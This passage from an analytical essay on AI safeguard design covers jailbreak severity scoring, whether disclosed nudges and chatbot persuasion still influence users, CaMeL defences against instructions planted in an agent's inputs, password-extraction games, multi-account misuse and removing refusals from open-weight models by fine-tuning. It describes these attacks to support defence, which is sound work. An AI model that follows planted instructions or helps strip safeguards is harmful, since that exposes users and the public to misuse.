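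### How secrecy enters the severity scale

The argument over Amazon's report was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act on it, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

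A jailbreak gets a score on each of four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

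The scores add up to a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational. Anthropic can raise the provisional level, for instance when it can't fix the problem quickly, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

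The scale's rating of the bypass in Amazon's report would depend almost entirely on the first question. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, the bypass is informational, however easy it was to find. If officials were right that it unlocked dangerous abilities, the simple prompts would count heavily against Fable 5, because attackers could easily find and use them. With a shared scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed tests they both accepted to settle the dispute. Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute, also has an interest in a scale that gives low ratings to bypasses that unlock only what rival models can already do.

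The discoverability score counts secrecy as protection. A technique that is public or trivially easy to find gets the highest score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted person has reported in confidence, can get zero. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the secret is a flaw and not the design. A jailbreak that thousands of people are sharing deserves more concern than one known only to a researcher and the company.

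Keeping a technique confidential is weaker protection than the technique requiring specialist skill, however, because someone else may find the same technique without the company knowing. The draft also doesn't make clear how to score a simple technique that a trusted researcher has reported privately. It could get the highest score because it is easy to find, or zero because it is confidential. The highest score seems safer, since an attacker could find the technique independently.

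A secret technique can also leak, which may raise its discoverability from the lowest score to the highest in a day while its capability gain stays the same. The company would have to rate it again and might then have very little time to respond. Anthropic partly recognises this distinction, saying that capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon a jailbreak could become a real problem. But the scale adds all four together, so a dangerous secret jailbreak could receive the same level as a milder public one. A company that uses the level to decide what to fix first might fix the dangerous one too late. Reporting the potential harm and the likely speed separately would avoid this.

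Anthropic presents the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism. It has promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

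Anthropic has since narrowed some of the safeguards it had deliberately made broad. In August 2026, it updated the biology classifiers so that Fable 5 would answer more everyday questions about health and education. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. This is a large gain for honest users, but finding out whether the new boundary is also easier for attackers to cross would require new attacks on the updated classifiers.

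The same applies to new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the red-teaming figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the original Fable 5 don't automatically carry over to it. A probe reads the activations of the model it protects, so a new model needs a newly fitted probe. Jailbreaking a more capable model may also be more dangerous, because it may give an expert useful help that earlier models couldn't. Much of a classifier's reputation therefore has to be rebuilt with each update, whereas a cipher can keep a reputation based on decades of failed attacks as long as its design stays the same.

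## Whether openly disclosed nudges still influence people

Anthropic built the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to withstand attempts to bypass them. Safeguards meant to help users, such as people in distress, face a different problem because those users can ignore the advice or close the window. These safeguards' effectiveness therefore depends partly on whether people still respond to an attempt to influence them after they notice it.

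Psychologists and economists have studied this question using nudges. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. The most common type is a default, the option people get if they do nothing. For example, far more employees save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out.

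*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments on the philosopher Luc Bovens's 2009 claim that nudges "work best in the dark". One reason disclosure might weaken a nudge is reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is threatening their freedom to choose. They may reject the favoured option, do the opposite in protest or think less of whoever is behind the nudge. But disclosure could strengthen a default option, because people may treat it as a recommendation once they know someone chose it for a reason.

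### Defaults that people know about

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that tells doctors what to do if a patient becomes too ill to decide. They were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times, with an average age of about 50. The form asked about five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, and came with answers already ticked, which favoured comfort for some participants and prolonging life for others.

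Some participants learned about the defaults before they filled in the form. The others learned afterwards and then filled in a second form with nothing ticked in advance. The table gives the average share of answers that favoured comfort.

| When participants learned about the default | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
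| Told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The default still influenced people who were told about it beforehand, but its effect was about two-fifths smaller. Most of the change came from people with the life-prolonging default, whose preference for comfort rose by 11 points, compared with 4 points in the other group. More than three-quarters of participants had chosen comfort as their general goal, so disclosure may mainly have helped people resist a default they disagreed with.

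The choices in Loewenstein and colleagues' study had no real consequences, and the participants were unusually well educated. Everyone was also told that other people had received the opposite default, which made it hard to see either default as advice. Disclosure might therefore weaken a default less if a company explained why it recommended that option.

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each in real money and asked how much of it they would give to a climate fund. Most groups saw a button suggesting €8, and some of these also read that this default might influence them, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both.

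| What the students saw | Average contribution | Share who gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default only | €3.24 | 20% |
| Default and its possible influence | €2.49 | 7% |
| Default and its purpose | €2.92 | 15% |
| Default, influence and purpose | €2.85 | 17% |

The differences between the four groups with a default were not statistically significant. To look for reactance, Bruns and colleagues also asked students whether the default had felt manipulative or made them angry, and measured how prone each student was to resist pressure in general. Neither measure helped explain the results.

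However, each group had only about 40 to 45 students, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if it was around €1.80 or more. The default's whole effect was €1.57. Mentioning its possible influence cut contributions by €0.75, almost half of that effect, and this could be either a real loss or chance. (These figures come from the working paper. The version published in 2018 had more participants and reached the same overall conclusion.)

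*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

This small advantage may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour striking results) moved the estimate slightly below zero, while another raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues used only studies that had a group with no nudge. Some disclosures told participants that complying would help the researchers, so people may have been responding to a request for help rather than to openness.

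The meta-analysis therefore gives little reason to think that disclosure usually stops a default from working or makes it work better. It has much less evidence on other nudges, because defaults account for 88 per cent of the effects it covers. Only two effects come from field experiments, both about food. The meta-analysis also leaves out the experiment on advance directives, in which disclosure seemed to weaken the default.

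### When disclosure weakens a nudge

Michaelsen found a few other experiments in which disclosure reduced compliance. In one, by Gråd and colleagues, the default was to donate part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. The share who donated fell from 62 to 50 per cent when people were told about the default. In another, disclosure reduced how often people chose luxury features for an imaginary apartment but not how often they chose environmentally friendly ones. In a third, researchers tried to steer people towards a risky lottery by telling them what others had chosen. This worked less well when the researchers disclosed the nudge.

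In each of these cases the nudge pushed people towards giving up money, spending more or taking a risk. Michaelsen speculates that disclosure matters most when a nudge conflicts with a person's values and interests. If so, someone who already wants to spend less time with a chatbot may welcome an open suggestion to take a break. But a reminder about delusions is meant to help people who are convinced that the chatbot has revealed a secret truth to them, and they probably won't welcome being told to doubt it.

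Disclosure may also have seemed harmless in most other experiments because many participants didn't take it in. In several studies, only about half of them or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had been told. Other participants noticed the nudge without being told. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed an undisclosed default, and almost 60 per cent did when a message pointed it out. If disclosure makes only about a quarter of people newly aware of a nudge, the measured effect of noticing it will be about a quarter of its true size.

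The effect of disclosing a nudge also depends on who discloses it and when. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues report in *Transparent by choice* (2022) that people comply more with online defaults when whoever set the default volunteers its purpose. In some of the experiments that Michaelsen reviews, people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they learned about the nudge only afterwards.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

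A default can work on people who barely think about it, because accepting it saves effort whether or not they know about it. A chatbot that questions a user's beliefs, however, has to convince the user. Experiments on persuasion are therefore a closer match for many wellbeing safeguards than experiments on defaults.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot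 argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The two groups differed in much more than secrecy, so this comparison doesn't show that openness makes persuasion more effective.

| | Covert persuasion | Open persuasion |
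|---|---|---|
| How often the topic came up | In 3.4% of conversations, and never for 40% of people | In the one conversation, for everyone assigned to it |
| Typical amount of text about it | 54 words | 212 words |
| Form | A remark or two in passing | A sustained argument |
| When the survey measured opinions | Often days or weeks after the last mention | Immediately afterwards |

The gap between open and covert persuasion narrows when the conditions are more alike. On a broader measure of opinion, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations and the covert treatment 0.034. The covert effect was about 0.07 among people who encountered the chatbot's arguments because of the hidden instruction, and about 0.14 among the subset of that group who had talked about a suitable topic in the last day. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media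 with a chatbot that had a similar hidden instruction to present it favourably, and these conversations moved opinion by 0.17. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect how much persuasion people received and how recently. A clean test of secrecy would give both groups the same arguments and tell only one group what the chatbot was doing.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can influence people who realise what it is doing. Participants rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, yet many still changed their minds.

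Users rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each question. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages during the study, but they were being paid to take part.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, came closer to isolating the effect of disclosure. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, every participant talked to a chatbot instructed to change their view on a political question. Some first read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The chatbots had the same instructions whether or not participants had seen the warning.

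The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This is similar to the two-fifths drop in the experiment on advance directives, although the settings are very different. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no clear difference, which suggests that people became more guarded once they knew the chatbot might be trying to persuade them, and that knowing its side added little. But the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

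The warning told people that the chatbot might be biased or manipulative, which is a good reason to discount what it says. A company disclosing a wellbeing safeguard would more likely explain that the chatbot sometimes questions people's ideas or suggests other sources of support because this can help them. Orchinik and Rand did not test a friendly explanation like this, and they left the effect of warnings on helpful persuasion to future research.

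The content of a notice seems to matter a good deal. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Labels attributing the messages to an AI or a human expert did not affect how persuasive the messages were, even though most people believed the labels. Such a label discloses who wrote a message but not that its author was trying to change the reader's mind.

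### Reminders that the user only overhears

None of these experiments tested a chatbot's wellbeing message. The closest equivalent in a chatbot is a visible message that suggests taking a break or gives the number of a crisis line. Users who know the message is automatic might find it less persuasive, but the phone number would still be correct, and someone who resented the message could call the number later.

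An injected reminder, such as Claude's long-conversation reminder, influences the user only through Claude's reply, so the research on nudges and persuasion applies only to how the user responds to that reply.

The nudge experiments are a poor match for the case of a user who finds a reminder in Claude's reasoning. In nearly all of them, participants learned about the nudge from a message clearly meant for them, whereas this user notices an influence that nobody seemed to want them to know about. Michaelsen points out that people might react more strongly in that situation, and that researchers have hardly tested it. Reading an instruction to watch for signs of psychosis, which Fitzgerald complained about, is also more personal than learning that someone has ticked a box on a form.

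Many participants in the experiments were also paid to stay until the end, whereas a chatbot user can leave at any time. Suppose 1,000 people are becoming detached from reality, and a sceptical reply from Claude leads 30 per cent of those who keep talking to it to seek help. If nobody sees the reminder and everyone stays, 300 people seek help. Now suppose everyone sees it and 20 per cent leave. If the reply is just as persuasive to the remaining 800, as the research on defaults might suggest, 240 seek help. If it is half as persuasive, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, 120 do.

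The numbers are invented, but they show why a company would need to measure both how many people leave and how the rest respond. It could randomly assign users to a chatbot that explains the safeguard in advance, one that lets them discover it in the reasoning trace, or one that hides it. If more people stayed and accepted the chatbot's doubts after an explanation than after an accidental discovery, the problem would be how they found out, rather than that they knew.

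## Which safeguards to design for full disclosure

A company can measure how people respond to a safeguard they know about only after designing it. It can't be sure what will leak, and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error even if nothing leaks. The designer therefore has to decide early which parts must work in full view and which can stay secret.

### A test for each safeguard

The test is to assume that users know everything about the safeguard except its keys, and then ask what still stops the harm. Kerckhoffs's principle makes the same assumption about people attacking a cipher. If the protection depends on a secret, it matters how fast the company could replace that secret after a leak. It also matters how bad a single failure would be. Giving a user instructions for a biological weapon, which can't be taken back, is much worse than reproducing a song's lyrics, for which a company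 can apologise.

If Anthropic uses a reminder that tells Claude to be careful with requests about hacking, it should write the reminder as if everyone will read it. The reminder acts on Claude, so it may well keep working after users have read it, and any new wording could leak as easily as the old. One failure might give a stranger some help with finding flaws in a program, but other safeguards would remain.

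The table applies the test to ten kinds of safeguard. The times are rough estimates, and the last column is a judgement.

| Safeguard | What still stops the harm if users know the design | How fast the company can replace a lost secret | What one failure could mean | Design for full disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's own judgement | No secret to replace; retraining is slow | A harmful answer, or many if the jailbreak spreads | Yes |
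| Injected reminders | The model still reads the text | Minutes, but the new text can leak too | Usually one worse reply | Yes |
| Classifiers | A wide safety margin | Days or weeks to retrain | Anything from minor help to weapon instructions | Yes |
| Classifier thresholds | The classifier's ability to recognise harm | Minutes, but attackers can measure again | More borderline requests get through | No, keep them private as an extra |
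| Identity checks and trusted access | Strangers can't log in as approved users | Minutes for a stolen login | An attacker gets a model with fewer safeguards | Yes, except the login keys |
| Account bans | The trouble of opening a new account | Days, for the signs that lead to a ban | The attacker carries on | Publish the rules but not the signs |
| Monitoring across many requests | Large tasks leave patterns that are hard to hide | Days, for the patterns it looks for | Misuse continues unnoticed | Publish that it happens but not the patterns |
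| Limits on an agent's actions | The agent can't take the action | No secret to replace | Misuse of an action the agent may take | Yes |
| Decoys | Nothing | Days, for a new decoy | A missed warning | No |
| Watermark keys | People can't easily forge the mark without the key | Minutes for new text, never for old text | A false or missing label | Yes, except the key |

A "yes" means the company should expect everyone to know the design, even if the safeguard is weak. Attackers can test trained refusals and classifiers repeatedly, so hiding the design mainly slows them down. Decoys fail the test completely, but a company can still use them because every other safeguard stays in place when a decoy fails.

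A watermark has a key in the cryptographic sense. In a typical scheme for text, the key determines a faint statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, and anyone who has the key can check for it. The company can publish the method as long as it keeps the key secret. If the key leaks, the company can use a new one for future text, but people could forge the old mark on text the model never wrote. Someone can also remove a watermark without the key, for example by rewording the text. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept this weakness but consider such marks useful for tracing where AI-generated content came from.

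### Access that depends on identity

A chat service usually can't tell its users apart, but a trusted-access scheme checks who they are. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme with three levels of access for security work. In one example, a user asks for code that exploits a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. A verified defender gets the code, but not help with running it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview version for specialists such as people who test systems by breaking into them with permission, gives that help. OpenAI says this version is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and isn't meant to be much more capable, so the important difference is who may use it.

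Anthropic has a similar scheme. In June 2026 it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its strongest cyber models, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It therefore gave those models only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models still block most cyber work, while approved professionals can now apply for one of three tiers with less restrictive classifiers.

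Applicants tell Anthropic who they are and what security work they do, and confirm that they have certain protections in place. If Anthropic approves them, it attaches a grant to their account. The grant can loosen Claude's restrictions, which Anthropic has promised never to do through injected reminders. Because the permission sits outside the conversation, nobody can forge it by typing a message.

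The scheme also has keys that Anthropic can replace. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, explains that API keys for members on the Defense Access tier expire every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment will therefore work for another three and a half days on average. By 15 December 2026, these members must stop using API keys and switch to a login method that a fake website can't capture. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access.

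An attacker who reads all these rules still has to get an approved account. In this respect, identity-based access comes closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than a classifier does. But attackers can get an account by bribing an employee or inventing a convincing company, and nobody can calculate how hard that is, as they could for guessing a 128-bit key. A login also doesn't show what someone intends to do. OpenAI therefore still blocks requests for help with things like stealing passwords, even from verified defenders, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

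Identity checks also shut out some honest people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest tier. A small security firm might lose work to a competitor with better access. A user who only wants to check their own program for flaws doesn't need to apply, since Anthropic says its public models can still do this, but they might need approval to get a working exploit that proves a flaw is real.

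### Agents that can't take the forbidden action

An agent with no tool for sending money can't send any, whatever someone tells it. A company can leave out the tools an agent doesn't need and announce this without weakening the protection. However, most useful agents need some risky tools. An assistant that answers email has to be able to send it, so an instruction planted in an incoming message might lead it to forward private files to a stranger.

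Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) deals with this by dividing the agent's work between two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a work chat and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the chat, writes a short program to read the chat, find Bob's address and send the message.
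2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the chat.
3. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the chat and returns the address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter compares the labels with a set of written policies and stops if a policy forbids the action.

An instruction planted in the chat can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program was never given that instruction. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy can keep the message from being sent to the attacker by allowing only addresses from a trusted source. But Bob's real address also came from the chat, so the policy would block the legitimate request too, and the user would have to provide the address.

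CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the agent's actions to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. If the plan is to write to Bob only if the chat mentions a delay, an attacker could invent a delay. But the attacker can't make the agent do something the plan doesn't include, even after reading the whole design, because CaMeL has no secret to discover.

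CaMeL makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem less hindered by having to plan before seeing the data, so the loss may continue to shrink.

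These tests used CaMeL without any policies, so they don't measure the drawbacks of step 5. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with policies on 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model completed 49. In 22 cases its plan was wrong, which a stronger model might have avoided. In at least 17 others, the policies blocked a plan for a legitimate task.

CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. When one CaMeL agent gives work to another, it may copy untrusted text into the instructions it sends, and the second agent then treats that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents with access to untrusted data has this weakness. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. They compared the versions on 949 attacked tasks for each of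 the five models.

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the reasoning behind the guarantee is more convincing than the zero in the table. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

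Other researchers have tried to improve CaMeL's checks. CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole plan, such as requiring a manager's approval before the agent disconnects a computer. *CaMeLoT* adds software that examines every path through a plan before the plan runs, and can send a plan that breaks a rule back to the model for correction. It caught all seven unsafe plans in a test designed around such rules, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to verify in advance where information will go.

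CaMeL protects users from other people's instructions, but it treats the user's own request as trusted, so it doesn't stop a user who asks for something harmful to others, such as malicious code. A company has to stop those requests in another way, for example with a trained refusal or a classifier.

### Restricting, layering and adapting

General-purpose chatbots can't have guarantees like CaMeL's, but their designers can combine imperfect safeguards. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied how to do this, using an online game in which players try to make an AI model reveal a password. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The game randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application. Each level's description hinted at its defence, so players knew something about it.

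Giving the application a narrower purpose made it harder to attack. With GPT-4o-mini, players beat an average of 1.50 levels when the model was a general chatbot, 1.12 when it discussed only certain topics and 1.01 when it only summarised text. The other two models showed the same pattern.

Layering helped because the defences had different weaknesses. One blocked certain words, another used a separate call to the same model to check the conversation, and a third gave the model longer instructions. When Pfister and colleagues replayed players' final prompts, only 14.5 per cent of the attacks failed against all three. Everyone who reached the last level, which combined the defences, had beaten each one separately, but only 2.9 to 6.4 per cent beat the combination, depending on the application.

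Pfister and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the game had adapted to the player by ending the session after three blocked messages. With the combined defence, this would have stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that had got past every layer. Some players might have been more careful if they had known about such a limit, but it would still have given them fewer chances to learn, much as a cash machine can keep a card after three wrong PINs even though everyone knows the rule.

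Each of these methods can inconvenience honest users. Longer instructions noticeably shortened the model's replies to ordinary questions, even when it didn't refuse them. A limit on blocked messages can punish people for a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest messages, about 8 per cent of people who send 100 messages will have at least three blocked. A company could raise the limit for long conversations, or have a person review the case before closing an account.

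### Watching accounts and patterns

A limit on one session does little if the attacker can open another. Applying the limit to an account works better, and also lets the company look for patterns across many requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used AI at each stage of recruitment. Requests for a cover letter or for help with an interview question look harmless, and only someone who saw the whole series could recognise the fraud.

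Brown and colleagues found that safeguards which assess each message separately often miss this kind of misuse. A system that records each user's requests and assesses them together is more promising, but it needs a stable way to identify the user, because attackers who know about the monitoring can split their work between accounts.

Some attackers do this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, nearly 700 each. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

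Anthropic still noticed that accounts in these campaigns shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Attackers can avoid some of these signs once they know about them, but hiding all of them makes a large operation slower and more expensive. Anthropic says it has built more tools for detecting coordinated accounts but describes them only in general terms. Publishing the exact patterns they detect would probably help the people running such accounts more than anyone else.

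### Secrecy as an extra layer

A simple calculation shows how much a company can gain by keeping such details private. Suppose an attacker who knows a classifier's exact threshold gets past it in 1 per cent of attempts, while one who doesn't know it succeeds in 0.1 per cent. The informed attacker needs 100 attempts on average and the uninformed one needs 1,000. If every attempt also carries a 5 per cent chance of a ban, the informed attacker loses about 5 accounts before succeeding and the uninformed one loses about 50. In general:

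expected accounts lost = chance of a ban per attempt ÷ chance of success per attempt

The next table adds a company that bans only 0.5 per cent of attempts.

| | Attackers know the threshold | The threshold is secret |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5% chance of a ban** | 0.5 accounts lost | 5 accounts lost |
| **5% chance of a ban** | 5 accounts lost | 50 accounts lost |

Secrecy and enforcement each multiply the number of accounts an attacker loses by ten, so together they multiply it by a hundred. The cost of the attack is that number times the cost of each account. If a new account costs $10, losing 50 of them costs $500, which a criminal group could easily afford. If each account requires a false identity that costs $2,000, the same attack costs $100,000.

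If the threshold leaks, secrecy stops helping against every attacker at once. The average number of accounts an attacker loses falls from 50 to 5 at the company with strong enforcement, and from 5 to 0.5 at the company with weak enforcement, where about two-thirds of attackers will now succeed without losing any. Before the leak, the second company might have believed it was as safe as one with strong enforcement and no secret. It should have judged whether its safeguards were acceptable by assuming the threshold was already public.

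The company can change the threshold, but attackers can immediately start measuring the new one. Stronger identity checks or faster bans would help for longer.

The calculation simplifies real attacks. Attackers learn from their failures, so their chance of success may rise with each attempt, and careful ones may be harder to spot. Once someone finds a jailbreak and shares it, other people can use it without losing any accounts. The company then has to repair the classifier, regardless of what it has kept secret.

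Even so, the calculation supports hiding details that help attackers much more than honest users, such as exact thresholds, numerical scores and the signs of coordinated accounts. The company should still give these details to independent testers. It also shouldn't use secrecy as a reason to postpone making the safeguard robust, as Anthropic did with its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

### When users have the weights

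Full disclosure tells users how a safeguard works, but it doesn't let them switch it off. Someone who has read a hosted classifier's full design must still send messages through it. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its classifiers or reminders, and no company can check their identity, watch their requests or close their account. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can trivially disable a separate model that screens messages, although that model may still prevent accidents and discourage unskilled attackers.

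Only the safeguards built into the weights remain, and users can change the weights by training the model further. Tse and colleagues report that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. For the largest models this requires expensive computers and some expertise, but a skilled team can do it once and publish the altered model for anyone to use.

Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. One approach, unlearning, is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite research in which unlearning hid the knowledge instead of removing it, and in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced methods withstand only several hundred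 steps of hostile training, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. This resistance might stop a casual user but probably not a determined one.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences, and cite studies in which it did not make models worse at unrelated tasks. A user can still give the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a search engine. Researchers also don't yet know exactly which material leads to which abilities, so they can't be certain what to remove.

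OpenAI used some of these techniques for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions OpenAI's finding that deliberately retrained versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability in dangerous areas. That result reflects what the models could do as well as how well their safeguards resisted tampering. According to the report, it is uncertain how well any of these methods would work against real attackers, partly because robustness is hard to measure.

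Developers might be able to encrypt parts of future open models so that the models run only on computers with permission to decrypt those parts. Tse and colleagues describe early work on this approach. It would restore some of the control that a company loses when it releases the weights, but nobody has demonstrated it with a frontier model.

For now, the most important safeguard for an open-weight model is the decision whether to release it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the technical options into five stages, from choosing the training data to monitoring the model after release. The developer loses most of its control once people can download the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by what a well-equipped attacker could make it do after further training, and setting a stricter limit on dangerous abilities than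 for a hosted model.

The framework also recommends releasing models in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write it, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped the release at any point before it published the weights, which it can't recall.
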